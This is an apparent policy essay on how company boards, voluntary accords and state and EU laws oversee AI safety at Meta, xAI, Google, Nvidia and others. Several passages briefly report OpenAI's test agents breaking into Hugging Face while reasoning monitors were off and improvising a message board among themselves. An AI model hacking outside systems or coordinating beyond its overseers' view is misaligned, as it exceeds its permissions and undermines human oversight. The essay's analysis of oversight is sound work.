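The provisions of the FTC's order that made the committee strong apply only to privacy. Suppose Meta's engineers want to train a chatbot on users' private messages. The privacy programme covers this plan, so compliance officers whom Zuckerberg can't dismiss have to deal with it, the assessor may examine it, and Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is following the programme. Now suppose tests suggest a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The committee may ask about it, but the order doesn't require a protected officer to report it, an assessor to check the tests or Zuckerberg to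 certify anything. Under the safety framework that Meta published in February 2025, senior managers decide whether to release such a model.

A second Meta committee could take up the question. Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) gives it the job of helping the board oversee risk and strategy. According to the proxy, it reviews strategic priorities and recommends how to balance growth against risk. It met twice in 2025, in the months after it was set up. Its members are Charles Songhurst, a technology investor; John Arnold, a former energy trader; Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship; and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that failing to develop AI that could have saved lives is "a form of murder". The committee seems unlikely to ask Zuckerberg to delay a model.

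Meta could oversee AI safety the same way it oversees privacy. The board could give the audit and privacy committee a safety officer whom only the committee could dismiss, and ask Zuckerberg to certify each quarter that Meta has followed its safety framework. But Zuckerberg would have to agree, and no government would enforce the arrangement, whereas the FTC enforces the one on privacy.

### xAI and the instructions given to Grok

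Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. It had given up that status by 9 May 2024, according to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission in favour of profit. xAI did not announce the change, so for more than a year outsiders could believe that its directors still had a duty to consider the public. Musk controlled the company and could have approved the change properly, in which case it was an authorised revision.

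Grok, the chatbot on Musk's social network X, provides the clearest evidence of how xAI controls its products. Like other chatbots, Grok processes standing instructions, called a system prompt, before it answers. Anyone who can edit the prompt can, within minutes, change what Grok tells millions of people.

In February 2025 users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it. On 14 May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised modification at about 3.15 that morning and had bypassed its code review. It did not name the person. It promised that employees would no longer be able to edit the prompt without review,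 began to publish its prompts and announced a 24-hour monitoring team.

Those measures did not prevent a worse failure in July. xAI had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and blamed an update, live for sixteen hours, that had made Grok imitate extremist posts on X. This time it did not call the change unauthorised. Musk had complained publicly about Grok's answers in June and announced on 4 July that Grok had improved significantly.

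According to xAI, individual employees made the first two changes without permission, and the company itself made the third, in July. It has not said who approved the July instructions or mentioned a director or committee in any of its explanations. If xAI's accounts of the first two changes are accurate, they point to weak internal controls rather than drift by executives. The July change is closer to drift, but it is hard to say what it departed from, because xAI had only a draft safety framework at the time. It had published the draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish one until August.

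At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

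CNN reported in January 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Musk had been unhappy with restrictions on Grok's image generator, that staff had raised concerns, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. If that is right, Musk knew about the restrictions and disliked them, so nobody had to hide the risk from him, and the safety staff had no one above him to appeal to.

The merger put xAI under a larger board that is no more independent of Musk. He chairs SpaceX's nine-member board, according to RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. The other directors include the finance chief, a Google executive and several venture capitalists who have known Musk for years. Musk elects a majority of the directors through his Class B shares and the rest through his share of the combined vote, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*. SpaceX also planned to use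 the exemptions for controlled companies, so it would not need a majority of independent directors.

Going public placed some outside checks on SpaceX. Nasdaq requires even a controlled company to have an independent audit committee, and shareholders can sue if the company misleads them about a serious risk. But Delaware's oversight duty does not bind SpaceX's directors, because the company moved its legal home to Texas in 2024.

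Musk's record with imposed controls is not encouraging either. In 2018 the US securities regulator settled a fraud case against him over posts about Tesla, his car company. The settlement required Tesla to form a committee of independent directors to oversee his public statements, and required him to get approval before posting anything that investors would consider important. Within five months the regulator asked a judge to hold him in contempt over a post that nobody had approved. The two sides settled that dispute by agreeing on more precise rules.

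### DeepMind's attempts to bind Google

Google is the only one of the three companies where the leaders of an AI laboratory tried to limit the owner's control in advance. When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* that the two companies had signed an agreement giving the ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created.

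Google never published the ethics board's membership. The board met in 2015 at SpaceX's headquarters, with Musk present, and apparently never met again. A few months later Musk helped found OpenAI, a competitor. DeepMind's founders had obtained a very broad promise, but it depended on an event that might be decades away and gave the board nothing to do in the meantime. Without regular meetings, the board couldn't build up the knowledge or habits it would need when it had to act.

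DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's, so that no single company would control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks earlier that year and put DeepMind's ethical reviews under a council made up mostly of Google executives. DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost money, its researchers depended on Google's computers, and in 2019 its parent had written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

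DeepMind was as dependent on Google as OpenAI was on Microsoft in 2023, and it had no legal control to offset this. Its founders had the most leverage before the sale, when they could have refused to sign until Google agreed to a specific oversight structure with immediately usable powers.

Google's attempt to bring in outsiders lasted only nine days. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight people who would meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. The members included Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. One member withdrew, and on 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had met.

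The council could only have given advice, so losing it reduced formal oversight only slightly. It was easy to abandon because it had no powers, no track record and no defenders inside the company.

### Who reviews Google's models now

Managers do most of the oversight at Google. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg. If a model reaches a danger threshold in the company's Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a response plan for one of these councils or a similar Google body to review. Their members are employees, so Pichai or the head of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, can ordinarily overrule them.

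Alphabet's board sits above them. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten nominees for the June 2026 board election, including both founders and Pichai. Two of the others, John Doerr and Ram Shriram, were among Google's first investors. In 2024 shareholders proposed adding AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit and compliance committee. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed. The following year Alphabet settled a derivative suit about competition law by agreeing to set up a separate board committee on risk and compliance and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. That committee could take on AI safety, and the White House Accord, which Google, Meta and xAI all signed in September 2026, also calls for a board committee. But a committee usually focuses on the problem that led to its creation, which for Alphabet's new committee was competition law.

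Google has already missed a commitment it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish information about the risks of its most capable models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and waited about three weeks to publish a short account of its safety tests. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the promise. Google argued that the first release had been experimental. Choosing that label would count as unilateral drift if executives did it to avoid the deadline and didn't tell the board.

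In February 2025 Google also dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It announced the change in a blog post that argued that democracies should lead in AI and did not mention a vote by Alphabet's directors. Hassabis co-wrote the post, eleven years after his laboratory had made a ban on military use a condition of its sale.

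## Nvidia's board and the departure of its founder, November 2026

Nvidia dominates the market for chips used to train AI models. Jensen Huang had led the company since co-founding it in 1993. Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, he had no supervoting shares, so the directors could dismiss him without fearing that he would vote them out. He resigned on 11 November 2026, three days after they opened an inquiry into him. Eleven days later, they voted to take him back after President Trump lobbied them.

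### A founder with few votes and a loyal board

WSVN's *Jensen Huang built the company that powers AI* reports that Huang is Nvidia's largest individual shareholder and cites a Forbes estimate that he is worth more than $150 billion. Even if all of that were Nvidia stock, he would own only about 4 per cent of a company worth $4 trillion.

Nvidia is a Delaware corporation, so its directors could dismiss Huang as chief executive but ordinarily couldn't remove him from the board. Because he resigned from both positions, they didn't have to dismiss him and then continue serving alongside him as directors.

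Huang's influence over the board came from his record and his long acquaintance with its members. Jo-Ellen Pozner, who studies corporate governance at Santa Clara University, told KTVU's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affairs scandal and Congressional scrutiny* that four of the ten directors had served since 1993, whereas directors typically serve for about ten years. Nvidia had also gone 33 years without a board chair, which she took as a sign that Huang controlled the board as well as the company. These directors had watched Huang turn a graphics chipmaker into one of the world's most valuable companies, and they had no plan for replacing him, although long service can also give a director the knowledge to challenge an executive.

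### From a statement of confidence to a resignation

In early November *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed China had recruited an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, to gather information about Nvidia. She had a personal relationship with Huang. The newspaper also reported that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips in two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Probe Into Jensen Huang After Affair Admission*. Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal* pointed out that no public finding has established the intelligence allegations. There is also no public evidence that Huang knowingly took part in an intelligence operation or that Nvidia lost any secrets. China denies the allegations.

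Nvidia had earlier said the pair's dealings were not unusual between a supplier and a customer. Huang had also denied that anything about the relationship was inappropriate, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia hires Wachtell lawyer Joon Kim to lead probe involving CEO Huang*. Nothing public suggests that the directors questioned him about it before journalists did.

On Sunday 8 November, hours after Huang admitted to employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife, the board announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate with outside lawyers. In the same statement, Nvidia wrote that the board had confidence in Huang and "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised. The directors had given an opinion on the main question before anyone had investigated it. YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before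 investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) argued that this cast doubt on their independence.

The independent directors' choice of investigator was more reassuring. On 10 November Nvidia announced that they had hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. In 2021 Kim had helped lead the sexual harassment inquiry that led Andrew Cuomo to resign as governor of New York. A board that wanted a gentle report would probably have hired someone else. But the announcement was only one sentence long and included no terms of reference, deadline or promise to publish the results.

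The directors also had good reason not to leave the work to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. A general counsel is the company's lawyer but usually reports to the chief executive, and Congress soon wanted to question Teter too.

The next day *The New York Times* reported a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive who reported to Huang, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*. The board accepted Huang's resignation the same day. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice it filed with the US securities regulator, names the finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and Harvey Jones as chair. Jones, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys, is one of the directors who have served since 1993.

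Neither the filing nor the press release gives a reason for the resignation. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* reported that the board had been preparing to oust Huang, and Reuters reported that the board had been considering his future, according to Beebom's *NVIDIA President Jensen Huang Resigns, Board Names Interim CEO* (2026). If these reports are accurate, the resignation was close to a dismissal.

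The directors were under heavy pressure by then. The chairs of three House committees had asked Huang for a briefing, and two senators wanted the government to preserve its records on Megaspeed. By early trading on 12 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen by as much as 19 per cent in less than a week, a loss of more than $855 billion, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026).

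### The directors change their minds

Huang soon said publicly that he was willing to come back. On 17 November, at the start of Nvidia's quarterly results call, Jones replied that the board had accepted the resignation unanimously and did not intend to reinstate him. An open letter asking for his return collected more than 100,000 digital signatures, including one from Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, according to Noroeste's *Nvidia restituye a Huang como presidente y CEO tras voto unánime* (2026).

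The board held out for five days before reinstating Huang. It voted unanimously to do so on 22 November, according to a regulatory filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors*. The board also gave Huang back his seat, and Jones stayed on as chair. Boyle, Green and Trentmann report in *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers* that Nvidia's senior leaders learned of the plan only at the last minute.

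Trump took the credit, telling CNBC, "I spoke to them, let me put it that way," and "I convinced them." According to TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return*, the news site Semafor reported that he had dialled into a board meeting, though Trump did not confirm this. Mint's *Inside Trump's Secret Mission to Bring Jensen Huang Back To Nvidia* cites a CNN report that he had also assigned Vice President JD Vance to run a 72-hour campaign to persuade the directors.

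On 23 November, Nvidia gave its own reasons for Huang's return. The board had met him several times and was satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". It had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made it confident that his return posed no national security risk.

Both reasons are weak. The directors judged Huang's candour before Kim, their own investigator, had finished investigating. On the security question, they relied on the government, which was also still investigating. On 12 November the attorney general, Todd Blanche, had announced that the FBI was investigating the Megaspeed executive and that the Justice Department had not determined whether she was a spy.

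The officials giving the assurance were not neutral either. Trump had personally invested in Nvidia, according to Business Standard, and Pozner noted that the government receives a share of Nvidia's revenue from sales to China. John Coffee, who teaches corporate law at Columbia, told Boyle and colleagues that the board seemed to be run "out of the hip pocket of the White House".

The directors had a respectable argument for taking Huang back. Nvidia's shares rose by about 31 per cent on the day of the announcement, enough to reverse a fall of almost a quarter. The directors would have found it hard to justify that loss to shareholders on the grounds of an executive's private life. The directors who dismissed Altman at OpenAI in 2023 had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, though they too gave way within days.

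### What the inquiry had turned up by December

On 4 December Nvidia told investors that it would file its full quarterly accounts late and that the inquiry had widened to Ajay Puri, its former head of sales, according to *Nvidia is probing ex-sales chief for relationship with Super Micro exec* (Gerut, 2026). Puri had a relationship with a sales leader at Super Micro, a server maker that was competing for Nvidia's chips. The inquiry also covers Huang's relationships with the Megaspeed executive and with several employees, and is examining whether any of them broke American law or company policy.

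The filing also disclosed "material weaknesses", flaws in a company's controls serious enough that a significant error in its accounts could go unnoticed. According to Business Today's *Governance crisis deepen*, Nvidia wrote that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and that senior executives had not reported relationships as company policy required. Nvidia found no errors in its past accounts. But Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* that the earlier approval of those controls by Nvidia's auditor, PwC, no longer holds.

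Huang and Teter had both appeared before Congress that week. Nvidia then began to re-evaluate its disclosures in light of those appearances, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Probes CEO Jensen Huang and Former Sales Chief Jay Puri*. Nvidia has not explained what prompted this.

The December filing makes the reinstatement look hasty. Less than two weeks after the board said it was satisfied with Huang's candour, the company admitted that its most senior managers had concealed things they were required to report. The inquiry has not yet found that Huang himself broke a policy, but if he did hide a relationship with a subordinate or a customer from the directors, that was unilateral drift.

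### Whether the board led or followed

One can see the directors as decisive. They opened an inquiry within days of the first reports, hired a formidable investigator and had an interim successor ready on the day Huang left. Trump was publicly supporting Huang at the time, so a board that simply obeyed the most powerful outsider would have kept Huang in November and would not have refused to take him back on the 17th.

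The less flattering view is that the directors acted only when outsiders forced them to. The House Foreign Affairs Committee first asked Huang for an interview on 5 November, three days before the board announced anything. The board then supported him until a second newspaper report made that untenable, and reversed itself again when the president insisted. Pozner suspects that some people inside Nvidia had known about the relationships for some time. If she is right, the directors either did not hear about this or did not act on it.

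The second view fits the evidence better. Each important decision came within days of outside pressure and went in the direction of that pressure. The directors did best in the one week when they held out against both Huang and Trump, with the share price low and no permanent successor in sight, and they deserve some credit for that.

The episode did produce some lasting changes. On 17 November, during Huang's absence, the board set up a National Security and Export Control Committee of only independent directors, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). Nvidia is also looking for its first chief compliance officer, who will report to the board's nominating and governance committee. At Meta, the Federal Trade Commission's order lets only a board committee remove the privacy compliance officers. Nvidia has not promised its new officer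 that protection, so Huang may be able to dismiss the person whose job includes reporting on him.

### Policing conduct and enforcing commitments

Nvidia's directors were dealing with one executive's conduct, which is much easier for a board to police than a safety commitment. Compliance with a conflict-of-interest policy is a question of fact, and a former prosecutor can read emails and interview people to find out whether Huang reported a relationship. Judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough requires a prediction on which experts disagree, so a chief executive who loses the argument can still find a qualified person who agrees with him.

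Executives also can't easily rewrite a conduct rule after someone has broken it. But they can ask the board to weaken a safety framework before it becomes expensive to follow, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and then there is no breach to investigate.

Nvidia's rule on disclosing relationships differs from a safety commitment mainly in what it costs shareholders. Nvidia earned nothing from executives hiding their relationships, so obeying the rule would have cost its shareholders nothing. They lost money when Huang was punished, because investors thought he was irreplaceable. A safety commitment costs money even when everyone obeys it. A board enforcing one would also have fewer allies. The FBI, several congressional committees and front-page reporters were asking the same questions as Nvidia's directors. A committee that delays a model because of an ambiguous test result may find that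 nobody outside the company has heard of the problem.

Other boards may still enforce safety promises that hurt the business, even though this one could not keep a chief executive out over his conduct, because delaying a model by a month is a much milder step than removing a founder. But the case weakens the hope that directors will be able to stand up to a founder once he lacks a controlling vote. Huang had perhaps 4 per cent of the shares, and he was back in eleven days. The case also complicates Toner and McCauley's argument, drawn from OpenAI's experience, that governments should do what boards cannot, because here most of the pressure on the board to give way came from the government.

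Nvidia's new export-control committee will face a test closer to enforcing a safety commitment. The company is re-examining whether some shipments to Taiwan complied with American export law. Customers headquartered there accounted for $30.3 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue in the latest quarter. If the committee finds that a twentieth of those sales carry too high a risk of chips reaching China illegally, stopping them would reduce revenue by about $1.5 billion a quarter. The committee would have to explain this to Huang, who has argued that America should not restrict China's access to its chips. It has one advantage over a safety committee, because the company can't revise export law, whereas the White House Accord that Nvidia signed in September is voluntary.

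## Rules that call for board committees and audits

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on AI safety. Each company promised to have an independent committee of directors oversee its safety controls. California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI that carry penalties, but neither law requires such a committee.

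### The Accord's four layers

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking into other systems.
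2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of directors that receives reports from all these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The fourth layer would give directors better information than most of them now get from managers. A committee would also hear from an outside auditor who had examined the controls, so an executive who left a failed test out of his summary would risk the auditor reporting it.

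The auditor assesses only "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. A company that decides to monitor one in ten of its agents' sessions would pass if the auditor confirmed that it did so, even if one in ten is far too few. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on the tests involved. If OpenAI had left them off deliberately, an auditor could have found that everything was operating as intended.

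The Accord also doesn't define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors and called the gap a "giant loophole". Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but she has a point. A company could hire an evaluator that depends on it for most of its income, or appoint a committee of the founder's old friends, and still claim to have kept its promise.

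The committee's powers are just as vague. The text gives it no express right to stop a release. The committee must "ensure any issues identified are remediated", which could mean that it may delay a model's release until managers fix a fault. But an executive could argue that fixing the fault a month after launch also meets the requirement.

Executives signed the Accord, but only a board can create the board committees it promises. For five of the six companies, the signatory was the chief executive, the person such a committee most needs to be able to overrule.

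### What happens if a company ignores it

The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start". The companies acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the document as in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) notes that some commentators doubt whether the controls are strict or clear enough.

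Voluntary promises can have legal consequences. If an AI company told customers that independent directors were overseeing its models when they were not, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could accuse it of misleading them, as it once accused Facebook of misleading users about privacy. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. He also helps lead the task force that works with the companies on the Accord. Duball pointed out that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

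The signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards also creates antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A committee faces less of this risk if it delays a model because of its own company's evidence than if it does so because six competitors agreed to slow down.

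### The first deadlines

The Accord set no dates when the executives signed it. Trump created the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October and appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter that month. On 3 December it met the signatories and announced the first deadlines, which *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) lists.

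By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company also "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the end of January to review compliance with the Accord.

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting added "heft" to the agreement. It did give outsiders something to check, since from January anyone can ask Meta or Nvidia who its auditor is.

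The deadline for directors is the least firm of the deadlines, because the companies "agreed" to hire auditors but only "aim" to have a committee meet. A single meeting in January about compliance with the Accord would be enough, although in September the companies had promised continuing oversight of every problem that the auditors find.

The deadline for hiring auditors came only four weeks after the meeting, which favours evaluators that a company already works with. OpenAI had tied its November agreements with four outside assessors to the Accord, so it may count one of them as its auditor. However, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

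All six companies have a board committee that could plausibly take on the role, though they may choose or create a different one.

| Signatory | Existing committee that could do the job | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Belongs to the Foundation's board and relies on managers for information |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Has only two members, and its powers are unclear |
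| Google | Alphabet's risk and compliance committee | Grew out of a competition-law settlement |
| Meta | Audit and privacy committee | Already oversees the accounts, privacy and much else |
| xAI | Audit committee of its owner, SpaceX | Musk's votes elect the directors |
| Nvidia | National Security and Export Control Committee | Concerned with who buys chips, not with how models behave |

The Accord's promise makes the least difference at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose committees already deal with safety. OpenAI's committee can also halt a release, a power the Accord does not require. At Meta and SpaceX, a new committee could give directors information they lack.

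### European and state rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary. But companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter requires companies to assign responsibility at every level for systemic risks, roughly those that could cause harm on a very large scale. A company is presumed to meet this requirement if a board committee or other independent body oversees the work, an executive monitors the risks, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the process is adequate. The executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development.

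That last condition is useful because it applies below the board, where information tends to get lost. It is in tension with OpenAI's July 2026 decision to put its safety department under the vice president of research and safety. OpenAI could still comply by giving the monitoring role to someone else, and the code allows other arrangements if a company can justify them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company decides what form that governance takes and doesn't need a board committee. A developer whose managers make every decision can comply by describing that arrangement and sticking to it.

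SB 53 does more for boards through its whistleblowing rules. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risk report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. These rules give safety staff a legal route to the directors that OpenAI's committee doesn't otherwise provide.

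New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the online essay *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, the state replaced the bill's mandatory safety duties with transparency requirements modelled closely on California's, amid industry lobbying that included attack ads against a co-sponsor. The final version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

| Rule | What it asks of the board | What it offers whistleblowers | Who enforces it, and the maximum penalty |
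|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An independent committee that oversees controls and audits | Nothing | Nobody; no penalty |
| EU code of practice | Oversight by a board committee or another independent body | No retaliation for telling the authorities about systemic risks; yearly information on the company's policy | European Commission, under the AI Act; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
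| California's SB 53 | No committee; directors receive whistleblower reports quarterly | An anonymous channel and protection from retaliation | State attorney general; $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No committee | No channel of its own | State attorney general; $3 million |

California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which Meta takes in every three minutes or less at its 2025 rate of revenue. The European maximum for Meta would be about $6 billion. A director who wants to delay a model can cite a fine of that size in an argument with a chief executive, but a $1 million fine hardly affects the decision. The state laws still have some effect beyond their fines, because directors who knowingly let a company break the law act in bad faith.

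Federal policy may weaken the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. According to Crowell & Moring, Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that covers internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. But Duball describes Congress as deadlocked and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

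### Compulsory audits and the choice of auditor

Illinois has gone further than California and New York on audits. Its SB 315 requires developers to have annual safety audits from 2028. The requirement removes one of the easiest kinds of drift, in which executives stop commissioning outside checks when they become inconvenient.

The value of an audit requirement depends on the quality of the auditors, and the market for AI auditors barely exists. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors will prefer lenient ones. Crowell & Moring reported that California passed laws in the autumn of 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. A more ambitious Californian bill from 2025, SB 813, would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. In the original version, certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries.

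That trade gives developers a reason to submit to inspection, but it is risky because if the certifier is lenient, victims lose a remedy and the public gains little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) favours keeping developers liable for severe harms, without a blanket exemption. It reviews an AI developer's policy blueprint and concludes that liability is what would give the blueprint's other obligations consequences. The blueprint mentions liability only as a principle, without setting a workable standard.

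The institute also questioned whether private firms should do the assessing. It suggested that a government team might start work sooner and be more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover. The argument about speed is persuasive because a team covering so few companies would be small. Independence is less certain, because the government that would appoint the assessors also lobbied Nvidia's directors to reinstate their chief executive while its own investigators were still at work.

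### Fan and Nguyen's proposal for a compulsory committee

Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board-level AI Safety Committee. The committee would consist of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, recruited from universities, AI laboratories and other companies. The National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body for start-up investors, could publish a list of willing candidates.

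The committee Fan and Nguyen propose would follow the risks and benefits of AI with help from experts inside and outside the company. It would review a compliance framework and recommend it to the full board, require periodic audits, and set up a structure for holding managers to the framework. They give it no veto over releases.

They argue that neither federal policy nor the lawsuits then under way, which mostly concerned copyright and privacy, addressed the problem that led OpenAI and Anthropic to create unusual governance structures. They also think those structures have failed. Their main evidence is that safety researchers kept leaving OpenAI after November 2023, including both leaders of the team responsible for controlling future, more capable systems. These departures show that OpenAI's structure didn't satisfy the people most worried about safety, but those people might equally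 have left a company whose statutory committee was overruled.

Fan and Nguyen take as their model the public company, whose board has audit, pay and nominating committees. The federal regulation they rely on is weaker than they suggest. As quoted in their footnotes, it mostly requires a company to "state whether" it has such committees and whether the members are independent. Other federal law and stock exchange rules require an independent audit committee. The public company is still a good precedent, and Fan and Nguyen could have copied the power those other rules give an audit committee to hire and oversee the auditor.

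One objection is that companies would treat the committee as a formality. It could meet four times a year, hear a presentation and approve the minutes. Fan and Nguyen's required audits would partly address this, because an auditor's report is harder to ignore than a manager's slides. A better law would also specify what the committee must see, such as raw test results and every decision in which the chief executive overruled the safety staff.

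Another objection is that there aren't enough experts. Three for each of the six signatories would be only 18 people, but most leading specialists, including Paul Christiano, have worked for one of these companies, own shares in one, or depend on one for access to models. Fan and Nguyen rely on people in the start-up world all knowing one another, which makes candidates easy to find but their independence hard to guarantee. One or two specialists per company, with a former regulator and a paid staff, would probably be enough.

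The proposal is weakest at companies where one person controls the votes. Musk could fill the three seats at SpaceX with qualified researchers who have no business ties to him, and decline to re-elect any who obstructed him. The law could make members hard to remove, as the FTC's order did for Meta's privacy committee, but it would also have to let someone other than the founder choose them.

A company can also escape a state's corporate law by moving its legal home, as SpaceX did. A federal law would close this gap. A California law might too, if it applied to anyone developing advanced models in the state and survived the legal challenge that companies would bring.

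Fan and Nguyen concede that the committee would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but argue that safety matters enough to justify it. Their argument is stronger for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing than for a twenty-person start-up that builds an app on someone else's model, so a sensible law would apply only above some level of revenue or computing power.

### How the rules would have worked in past cases

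On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary of the report, company emails show that executives pressed for faster testing, and the testing took place without appropriate security checks. OpenAI's own account of the incident describes missed signals below executive level but does not mention executives pressing for faster testing.

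SB 53 was already in force, so if an employee had used the anonymous channel in the spring, OpenAI's directors should have received the complaint within about three months, possibly before the attack. If employees told only their managers, the law didn't require anyone to tell the board.

The Accord's four layers might have done better, since a team that checked the controls every day could have connected the agents' improvised message board in May with the alarm in June. An annual audit like Illinois's would probably have fallen outside the six weeks or so between the first sighting and the attack.

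SB 53 would have helped less with OpenAI's failure to write down safeguards for "Critical" models before it classified Astra as one. OpenAI had promised to do so in its *Preparedness Framework*, but it wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law. A developer can therefore keep its strict promises out of the document that legally binds it. Legislators could prevent this by making companies follow every safety policy they publish, though some companies would respond by publishing less.

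Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published any account of the model's safety tests. SB 53 would have made a clear difference, because it now requires a summary of the risk assessment no later than the launch. The fine is trivial for Google, but publishing on time also costs little, so the penalty doesn't need to be large.

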